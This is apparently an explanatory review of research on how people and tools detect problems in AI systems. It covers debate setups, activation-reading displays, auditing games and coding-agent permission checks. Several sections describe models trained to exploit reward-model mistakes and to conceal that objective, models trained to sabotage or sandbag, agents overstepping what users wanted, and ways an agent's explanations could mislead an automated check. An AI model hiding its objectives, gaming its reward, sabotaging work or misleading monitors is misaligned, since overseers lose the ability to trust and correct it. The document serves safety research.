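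Agreement between two AIs can make people's decisions worse. Gor and colleagues' quizbowl teams were much more likely to give up a right answer when both of their AI teammates agreed on a wrong one. The studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues each used a single model for both debaters, with instructions that made the two copies disagree. If the model had had a hidden objective, both copies might have pursued it while appearing to argue.

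Carro and colleagues' experiment with panels of AI judges gives some idea of what happens when helpers share faults. They gave some judges on each panel a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them discuss a debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models made the difference.

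AI debaters trained to win may also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. The debaters in both human experiments followed instructions but had no such training. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) that trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. The judge became more accurate on mathematical problems, but the debaters did learn to exploit its mistakes.

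## Experiments that show users what is happening inside the model

A second AI that warns people about an adviser, or argues with it, usually has access only to the adviser's words. Researchers can also measure what happens inside a language model as it prepares an answer, and this internal activity may be harder for the model to disguise than its text. Expert auditors use similar methods to look for hidden objectives, but a few researchers have built displays that show these measurements to users without technical training.

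### From activations to a number on a screen

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In one version of Meta's Llama 2, each list has 5,120 numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that many concepts and traits correspond to directions in this space. If sycophancy has such a direction, the point lies further along it when the model is flattering someone.

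To find the direction, researchers write pairs of opposite instructions, one telling the model to flatter the user and the other telling it to be candid. They ask the model the same questions under both and record its activations. The average for the flattering answers minus the average for the candid ones is the direction, often called a persona vector. If v is this vector and a is the model's activation at some moment, the score is:

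s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line is the squared length of v. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (4, 5) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for candid ones. Then v is (3, 4) and ‖v‖² is 25. The average flattering answer scores 32/25, or 1.28, and the average candid answer scores 7/25, or 0.28. The two averages always differ by exactly 1. A display then rescales the score and draws it as a bar or a wedge.

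A linear probe is similar, but it learns its direction from labelled examples by finding the weights that best separate them. It usually outputs a probability, such as a 90% chance that the user is an adult. Neither method relies on the model to describe itself, which is an advantage because models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable.

### A display of what the chatbot assumes about its user

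TalkTuner, an early dashboard of this kind, showed users a chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read these attributes from a Llama 2 chatbot. Users could also change an attribute and have the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried it. Nearly half identified some biased response, largely by comparing answers under different settings, so the controls may have helped more than the readings. One participant had asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. In the researchers' own tests, the same change led the chatbot to claim that there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

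The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations written by language models playing users. With real people, they were right about 78% of the time after six turns. In some of the cases they got wrong, the probes may have correctly read the chatbot's own mistake about the user. For example, the dashboard classed one man as female, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him.

Ten participants said their trust depended on whether the dashboard had described them correctly, which they could check because they knew their own age and gender. But a chatbot that guesses a user's age correctly may still give dishonest advice, and users have no comparable way to check a reading of its sycophancy.

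### A display for people designing a chatbot

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, tested a display of the chatbot's traits instead of the user's. The researchers asked 80 people to design an emotionally supportive companion by writing instructions for a small Llama 3.2 model. Participants first predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each of 16 traits, arranged in eight opposite pairs such as sycophantic and honest. Then 42 of them saw the model's scores in a "sunburst", a ring of wedges that extend further for stronger traits, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could chat with their companion for 10 minutes and go back to rewrite its instructions.

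On average, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that Karny and colleagues could analyse. The toxic trait never registered. Participants expected their chatbots to score higher on empathy, encouragement and honesty, and lower on sycophancy, than they actually did. The researchers call this an optimism bias.

Participants predicted better than this result suggests. For all 15 traits, those who predicted higher scores tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. They had a fair idea of which instructions would produce a more empathetic chatbot, but not of how high the score would be. The 15 traits also come from only eight scores. A person who overestimates a chatbot's humour will probably underestimate its seriousness, and the study counts these as two misjudgements.

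The display had no measurable effect on the chatbots people made. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for the others, and their finished chatbots had similar scores. They still rated the display's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

The group with the display also trusted their chatbots more afterwards (5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for the group without it). However, they had started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. This difference in final trust was also the only significant one among 10 comparisons of questionnaire answers, so it is weak evidence that the display raised trust.

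One participant's comment suggests how a display might expose a problem. The participant had told the chatbot to be truthful, but saw in the sunburst that honesty was not a priority. According to the participant, the bot then "presented false information."

### A display that follows a conversation

A chatbot's instructions don't determine how it will behave 10 messages later. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) therefore built a display that updates after every message. It keeps the sunburst, adds a chart of how a chosen trait has changed during the conversation, and flags the trait that has just changed most. The scores come from a larger Llama 3.1 model and cover empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness, each paired with its opposite.

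In the experiment, 246 adults in the United States took part in two sessions, one with an obedient assistant and one with an opinionated chatbot willing to play any character. In each session, they read the chatbot's instructions, rated the traits they expected it to show on a scale from −10 to +10, chatted freely for 10 minutes and rated the traits again. Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second, 81 people again had none, 85 had a sunburst display that showed only the effect of the instructions, and 80 had the updating display.

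The researchers measured each person's error as the typical gap between their ratings and the model's scores. In the first session this gap was about 6 or 7 points on the 20-point scale. The table shows the improvement in the second session, in standard deviations.

| Ratings | Scores used for comparison | Either display against none | Updating display against fixed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | From the instructions alone | 0.49 | Both displays identical at this stage |
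| After the chat | From the instructions alone | 0.34 | Not significant |
| After the chat | At the last message | 0.35 | Not significant |
| After the chat | Average over the conversation | 0.36 | 0.32 |

An improvement of 0.36 is modest. If errors follow a bell curve, the average person with a display was closer to the scores than about 64% of people without one. The display mainly helped people talking to the role-playing chatbot, whose behaviour was harder to judge.

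These results don't quite show that people can predict drift, a gradual change in a chatbot's behaviour, because nobody had to predict how the chatbot would change. Participants made their first ratings with the sunburst in front of them, so Karny and colleagues treat the first row mainly as a check that people understood the sunburst. The comparison with the scores at the last message comes closest to testing whether people kept track of a change, and the updating display had no clear advantage on it. The display's one significant advantage, in the last row, was on the measure the researchers considered most important, but they had not preregistered the study and the result could be a fluke (p = 0.037).

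People without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, and trusted it more, though their ratings did not become more accurate. People with a display showed no significant increase in confidence or trust. The paper describes this as tempering overconfidence, but it reports changes within each group and does not test whether those changes differed between groups. The trust result, at least, is in the opposite direction from the companion experiment's.

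### Why better ratings did not mean better designs

The two MIT experiments measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. In the conversation experiment, people succeeded by giving ratings close to the model's scores, and the display showed them those scores. In the companion experiment, a display could succeed only if people noticed something they disliked, worked out which words had caused it and decided a rewrite was worth the trouble. Rewriting also erased the conversation so far.

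Most designers had little reason to use the display, because both groups were very satisfied with their companions, at about 6 out of 7. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to need a display, and that people might use one better after several sessions. They did not ask participants to predict the traits again after seeing the display, so it may have improved their understanding without the experiment recording it. The later experiment did not record decisions, so people with better ratings might still have acted on bad advice.

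Two participants in the conversation experiment used the display very differently. One, who expected an empathetic chatbot, asked nine questions on topics from national politics to retirement savings and watched which ones changed the readings. This participant's final rating was close to the chatbot's average score, which was negative. The other looked at the display as it updated but preferred to judge the text, and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" although its empathy score had been negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this judgment as one of the larger errors in the study, but the score may have been wrong instead.

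### Whether the readings are accurate

The conversation experiment scored people against the display's own numbers, so a display with meaningless numbers could produce the same improvement if people believed it. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not just copy an answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single turn. This shows that people combined the readings over time, but not that the readings were accurate. A group with a scrambled display, and independent judges who rated the chatbot's replies, would have helped to test whether they were.

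The researchers also tested the scores by having another model write instructions that called for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores rose almost in a straight line with the level (R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits, where 1 is a perfect line). Three people rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings were on average about one point away from the intended level. In the companion experiment, which used a smaller model, R² was lower for two traits that matter for deception (about 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination).

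All these checks concern instructions, not replies. The score also comes from the last piece of the user's message, before the model has written anything, so it may partly reflect the topic. Two participants saw empathy scores fall in conversations that included questions about retirement savings, where a factual answer might be considerate. In the first session, people's ratings were further from the scores after 10 minutes of chatting than before. The researchers conclude that users can't infer the model's state from its text, but it's also possible that the scores don't describe the behaviour users see.

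Even a score that rises and falls correctly may have its zero in the wrong place. The displays label positive sycophancy scores "sycophantic" and negative ones "honest". But in the example with two activations, the average candid answer scored 0.28, so the displays would label it sycophantic. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, note that scores of this type are not centred on zero, and the formula in the MIT papers includes no correction. A straight-line fit can't reveal the problem, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how well the line fits. A misplaced zero could therefore explain some of the supposed misjudgements in both experiments.

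Bajwa and Poesio also tested directions for deception in the Llama 3.1 model used in the conversation experiment. They removed the last five words from true facts and inserted each shortened fact as the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The reply was identical both times, so the probes could separate the two conditions only by differences in the model's activations. On new facts presented in the same way, the best probes separated them perfectly. On scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie, the best AUC was 0.706, where 0.5 is chance.

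An AUC of 0.706 corresponds to a signal-detection d′ of about 0.8. A probe with that d′, set to flag 5% of honest answers, would catch only about 19% of deceptive ones. If 1% of answers were deceptive, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. Bajwa and Poesio report that researchers at Apollo Research reached an AUC of 0.964 on the same scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model instead of an eight-billion-parameter one. With the same false-alarm rate and the same share of deceptive answers, that probe would catch about 82% of deceptive answers, and about 14% of its alarms would be correct. Deception may therefore be easier to detect in larger models, but these are still scripted lies. The detector that failed on Wen and colleagues' programming model had also done almost perfectly on deliberate deception.

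Sycophancy probes also need to distinguish flattery from honest agreement, although both may produce the same reply. Bajwa and Poesio included honest agreement among their training examples but did not check separately whether their probes could tell it from flattery. The sycophancy reading also changed little in the conversation experiment. Messages written to provoke sycophancy raised the assistant's score by only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for messages written to provoke empathy.

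### False readings and misplaced trust

A company that controls both a chatbot and its display can falsify the display. Karny and colleagues give the example of a provider that lowers the sycophancy reading so that users think the chatbot's claims are more factual. Users could not tell, because checking a reading requires access to the model's activations. Outsiders can recalculate the readings for a model that anyone can download, such as Llama, but not for a private model.

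A provider could mislead users without showing any false numbers, by displaying six reassuring traits and leaving out a worrying seventh. Even an honest designer has to choose which traits to show, and that choice can hide what matters. The updating display draws attention to whichever trait has changed most, so users could miss a small rise in sycophancy while the chatbot becomes much more formal.

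The labels can also mislead, because "honest" in these displays means only the opposite of sycophantic. If a hidden objective led a chatbot to recommend a bad investment without flattering the user, the display could label it honest. A user who trusted that label would be worse off than one who had no display.

Nobody appears to have tested whether people over-rely on a display of activations. Karny and colleagues raise the possibility that users will come to depend on such displays, but did not test it. In one suggestive case from their experiment, a participant with the fixed sunburst used it to guide their ratings and hardly revised them after the chat. That participant's final ratings were much closer to the scores from the instructions than to the chatbot's average scores. People with the updating display also consulted it more often than people with the fixed one, which would help or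 harm them depending on how good the readings were.

Evidence from other kinds of explanation gives some reason for concern. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites an observation from clinical decision support that fuller explanations could both increase trust and lead to over-reliance. Huang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that earlier explanation tools often made little difference to over-reliance.

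*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment on displays simpler than activation displays, such as confidence and source labels. Participants saw them beside correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, and rated their trust before and after learning the correct answer. Researchers could adapt this design to test activation displays by pairing right and wrong readings with right and wrong answers, and recording which answers people accepted.

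The larger gap is that no study is known to have tested such an interface with a model that was deceiving its users. Huang and colleagues' survey of these interfaces lists only three for lay users, TalkTuner and the two MIT displays, and none of the three was tested this way. Smith and colleagues showed that warnings can protect people from a manipulative chatbot, but they based the warnings on the chatbot's written plan, not its activations.

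### Simulating a direct connection

People can decide not to believe what a display shows them, but they might not have that choice if an implant altered their brain activity directly. MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* explores such an implant, which would couple person and machine more closely than any tool in the experiments so far. The study has no human participants. Instead, a language model stands in for the person, and a second system, the "AI-Symbiont", reads the model's activations and pushes them along chosen directions.

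Pushes that suited the task improved the stand-in's performance, but misaligned ones impaired it more. MIT Media Lab infers that the risks of a badly aligned implant may greatly exceed the benefits of a good one. If such an implant also changed how a person evaluated its suggestions, they would lose the independent view needed to check them. In Clark and Chalmers's terms, they would endorse its output automatically.

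The simulation is weak evidence about people because the imbalance may come from the method. Bajwa and Poesio found that pushing a model's activations a long way in either direction often made its writing less coherent, even when the push was towards the behaviour they wanted. A language model that already does a task well is also easier to make worse than better, because it has little room to improve. Nobody knows whether a human brain would respond the same way.

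## Audits in which expert teams look for a model's hidden objective

Professional researchers have studied models that are hiding something, but activation displays for ordinary users have not yet been tested on such models. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and investigators who don't know the objective try to identify it. The organisers know the answer, so they can mark the investigators' reports.

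### Training a model to please its scorer

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind at Anthropic, and several later exercises copied it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes how they built a model that exploits its reward model, a separate model that scores a chatbot's answers during RLHF. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot with information about those mistakes could learn to aim for high scores instead of good answers.

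The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. For example, reward models supposedly favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and penalise answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up blog posts, company memos and paper abstracts that presented the mistakes as real, often citing a fictional Oxford study.

Next, they rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the mistakes. It began to exploit the other five as well, although they had not rewarded it for that. It also sometimes exploited new mistakes described only in a news article in its prompt. It did what the article described more often when the article was about reward models' mistakes than when it was about the tastes of another group, such as mathematicians. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just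 47 habits. By "objective" they mean only that the model behaves consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including unfamiliar ones. At first the model sometimes admitted the objective when asked, so they trained it not to.

### What the four teams did

The teams knew only that they were looking for concerning behaviour and its causes. They had about a day to explore freely. The organisers would then tell them about one of the model's odd habits, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. The teams would have about two days to explain it and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the reward model's supposed mistakes and identify more than 90% of them.

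Three teams received the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data. About one in 10,000 items in the largest sample came from the invented documents. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

Two teams could also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a set that often contains a million or more. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the training passages in which it is most active.

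| Team | Access | How it found the invented documents | Hours worked until then | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAE | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAE and behavioural tests | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Behavioural tests and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Never found them | Over 14 | Over 70 |

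In Team 1, a single researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, and looked at which features became active. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose training passages discussed the flaws of reward models.

Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its odd behaviours, such as adding film recommendations to unrelated answers. It then put the list into a prompt, and the eighth most active feature led the team to the documents.

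Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies, phrased as if the model were making private notes, and let the model continue. Among hundreds of replies, the team noticed mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. Before searching the data for those terms, it searched for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional name from a training example, and found it in one of the invented documents. The match was luck, because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names. Marks and colleagues believe the team's next search would have succeeded anyway.

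Once a team had found the documents, it could read the list of mistakes there or ask the model what it knew about the study. Team 4 never found them. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but it identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours and never found their cause. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out simpler explanations, such as someone having trained the model in each habit directly. The model would have described the Oxford study in detail if asked, but Team 4 didn't know the study existed.

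The result of three successes out of four is better than the two out of three that the original plan would have produced. Marks and colleagues had intended to have only one team with SAEs, but one of its members, working in New York, found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the team in California had woken up. The organisers then split the team in two, so Team 1 became a separate team only because it had already succeeded. Its time of 1.5 hours is that of the quickest member of a larger group, not the time an auditor with an SAE usually needs.

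### Training data and interpretability

Team 3 did not use the weights, so the main difference between its access and Team 4's was the training data. Access to the data "proved crucial", according to Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers. The comparison is imperfect because the teams had different people and Team 4 had one day less for the second part.

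The contribution of interpretability methods, which read a model's internal workings, is harder to judge. Marks and colleagues first thought that Team 1 had uncovered knowledge the model was concealing. They then ran an ordinary semantic search with Team 1's sentence as the query, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search did not use the audited model, so Team 1's feature may have become active just because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving.

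SAEs did better when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour. Searching the training data with a recipe that oddly contains chocolate returns other recipes, but when the model writes such a recipe, the active SAE features include some about reward models' mistakes. Marks and colleagues could also change how likely the model was to write the odd text by strengthening or weakening these features, though often in the opposite direction from what they expected.

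They already knew the answer when they ran these follow-up tests, so a blind team might not have thought of them. The SAEs also depended on the training data, which contained the invented documents. The teams trained the SAEs on this data and interpreted each feature by reading passages from it. No team had SAEs without access to the training data, so the game's results don't establish what interpretability would have achieved alone.

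Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this point in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained the downloadable Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents and examined it with an existing SAE that had not been trained on them. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a supposed mistake, for instance by recommending a film or giving a country's population in brackets. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who didn't know the answer might have ignored it.

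Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues replicated the model but did not run a game with human teams, so they did not test whether the auditors' success would replicate. When Marks and colleagues had their model complete a text about "the assistant" instead of answering as one, it revealed relevant information in 11.4% of its continuations. In the replication, the rate was close to zero once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

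### AI agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often they succeed. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

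The human teams with similar access had all succeeded, so the agents of mid-2025 were much less reliable than these specialists. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated its score.

To test agents on more than one model, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its 10 final guesses was right.

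With only chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts and collect the replies, raised this to 58%. SAEs added little overall, although on one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation they raised the agent's successes from one run in 16 to eight. With simpler tools that needed no access to that model's internals, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Agents often left useful tools unused or drew the wrong conclusions from relevant evidence.

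The agent's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The model in Marks and colleagues' game had also learned from documents, so it may have been relatively easy to audit.

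Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, as did the single model in Marks and colleagues' game. Both exercises therefore measure something like a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate. An agent that makes 10 guesses about every model might well report several faults in a harmless one.

### People and agents together

The best evidence about people working with agents comes from an exercise that included harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, along with scores and summaries. A researcher who does the same job before Anthropic's releases then had two hours to classify the five models.

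The researcher classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do about once in 32 attempts. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them, because even the benign models often misbehaved. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

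The pair therefore did better than the agent alone, but Treutlein and colleagues did not test a person without the agent. A person could not have read all the conversations in two hours, which allowed less than four seconds for each, but might have found the sabotage by questioning the models directly. An agent better at summarising might also have needed less help. The exercise had only one auditor, who was also one of the researchers, and the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), an exercise by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a blinded team could not reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from benign ones.

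In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people try to provoke harmful answers from shopping chatbots, both alone and with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The average success rate of the attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents' help. But people often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with few changes. The study didn't test the agents alone, so it isn't clear how much the people added. The chatbots also had no planted objective, so the study didn't test whether the agents help people find one.

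No known study of hidden objectives has compared people, agents and pairs on the same task, so nobody has shown that pairs do better than both people and agents working alone. A study of a different task, assessing whether social-science results could be reproduced, gives a reason to doubt that they would. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI but no better than teams working without it.

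### Objectives that nobody planted

An auditing game is most informative when the auditors fail. If specialists with 70 hours can't find an objective, people with less skill and time probably won't find it either. It is harder to generalise from success, because a real objective might emerge from many small influences in training, with no document that states it, and nobody would be able to check whether the auditors' report was correct.

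Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected surprising model behaviours, such as an odd coding mistake, and edited the prompts to see which changes affected the behaviour. They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Agents that could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two other tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that saw only the conversation.

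The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. Their output usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours were simple, and that the tools might reveal more about a model writing code to fool its grader, for example. The auditors in this experiment were AI agents, and human auditors might make better use of the tools.

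These exercises provide only indirect evidence about ordinary users, who have a chat window like Team 4 but lack its expertise and time. But users don't always need to find the cause of a model's odd behavior. Team 4 could see that the model behaved strangely, and someone who gets an omelette recipe with chocolate in it can leave the chocolate out without knowing about reward models. A user with a worrying symptom is in more danger, because if the model doesn't recommend seeing a doctor, nothing in the answer looks odd.

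## Deployed systems: what people approve and what they miss

Many people who use AI at work have to decide whether to let it act, though few investigate it as an audit team would. Programmers may make this decision dozens of times a day if they use a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on their computer and asks permission before many of its steps. The company that makes the agent can count how often they approve or refuse, which shows how people check AI in their own work rather than in an experiment.

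### Permission prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gave the figure as 93%. The company describes the problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to prompts after approving many of them.

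A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of inattention. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But the 97% approval rate also leaves out commands that run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program.

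People reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a task, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to take a single step. The comparison doesn't measure vigilance, since a user may reject a plan they consider safe because they prefer another approach. But it suggests that people will read and dispute an agent's proposals when they are deciding about the work as a whole.

### One dangerous command among many

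To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The company reported five of the numbers in this table, and the other four follow by subtraction.

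| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so people would have added only 0.6 percentage points to the check's total. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They stopped six, which suggests that people and the check tended to miss the same commands.

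If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, then at these rates people would have to review about 175,000 commands to stop one that the check would have allowed. If they rejected 3% of the harmless commands, they would also block more than 5,000 harmless ones. As with a highly accurate AI, human review is worthwhile only if the rare catch prevents enough harm.

People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50. Shorter sessions would not have solved the problem, because people missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

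### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for many customers, a change it has since announced for most of its Claude apps too. It therefore had an interest in showing that people are poor reviewers, but the gap is so large that a few design choices are unlikely to have produced all of it.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own code and had no files or customers to lose. They also knew less about the project than its owner would, so they may not have recognised that a command had nothing to do with the task. But they knew that someone was evaluating their work, which could have made them more careful.

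More fundamentally, Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity, d′. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, d′ would be about 0.8. This is well above the average for human lie detection, and would mean that a strong reluctance to reject anything was a large part of the problem. If they rejected 10%, d′ would be only about 0.2, which is close to guessing.

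The March post gives both error rates for an earlier version of the automated check, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. These rates give a d′ of about 3.6. With only 52 cases, though, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

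Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Few of the testers seem to have reviewed actions that carefully. Someone responsible for a company's main database might review commands that affect it much more closely than a paid tester would, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

The company also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. However, users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

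### What the check cannot see

The automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent could use them to lead the check to a bad decision. When the researchers restored them and the output of the agent's tools, the check performed worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. A programmer who reads an agent's reasons for running a command gets more context than the check, but also sees any false justification.

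In the experiment with testers, no agent was trying to deceive anyone. The dangerous commands were obvious, so people would probably do no better with commands an agent had disguised. Anthropic designed the check mainly for agents that overreach or make honest mistakes, and wrote in March that it didn't currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. It later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Both the agent and the check run on Anthropic's models, so they may share faults, as two debaters built from one model may.

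### Code that works but is not secure

Besides approving an agent's actions, programmers have to judge the code it writes. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional developers to complete two security tasks in Java: opening an encrypted connection to a server, and letting an application count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and the other without AI. The developers knew that the researchers would assess the code's security as well as whether it worked.

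| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection task: working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Connection task: average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Gmail task: working programs | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Gmail task: average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure programs, both tasks | None | None |
| Developers who recognised that their program was insecure, both tasks | 8 of 44 | 3 of 44 |

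Copilot helped developers finish their tasks but had no significant effect on security. In the connection task, no program checked that the server's name matched its certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, so an attacker could have posed as the server. The developers made the same kinds of mistake with and without AI, so most of them probably lacked the knowledge to notice what was missing. Copilot still changed the practical risk, because it doubled the number of insecure Gmail programs that worked well enough for someone to use.

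Every program was insecure, but in about 70% of cases developers agreed that they had solved the task securely. Fewer recognised a problem when they had used Copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Like the experiment with planted commands, the study measured how often people missed a problem but not how often they raised a false alarm, so it can't show whether developers would have rated secure code any higher.

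Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert, but the first program Copilot wrote accepted any certificate, including a forged one. When the developer asked it to double-check, it fixed the flaw. The other developer asked for a security review, received useful advice and finished the task without acting on it.

Mousavi and colleagues then asked Copilot for a security review in the 38 conversations they could reopen. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings and 42% of the missing checks on the server's name. Copilot neither fixed nor mentioned several serious flaws in the Gmail programs. The study used Copilot with GPT-4o, and newer models may write safer code or review it better.

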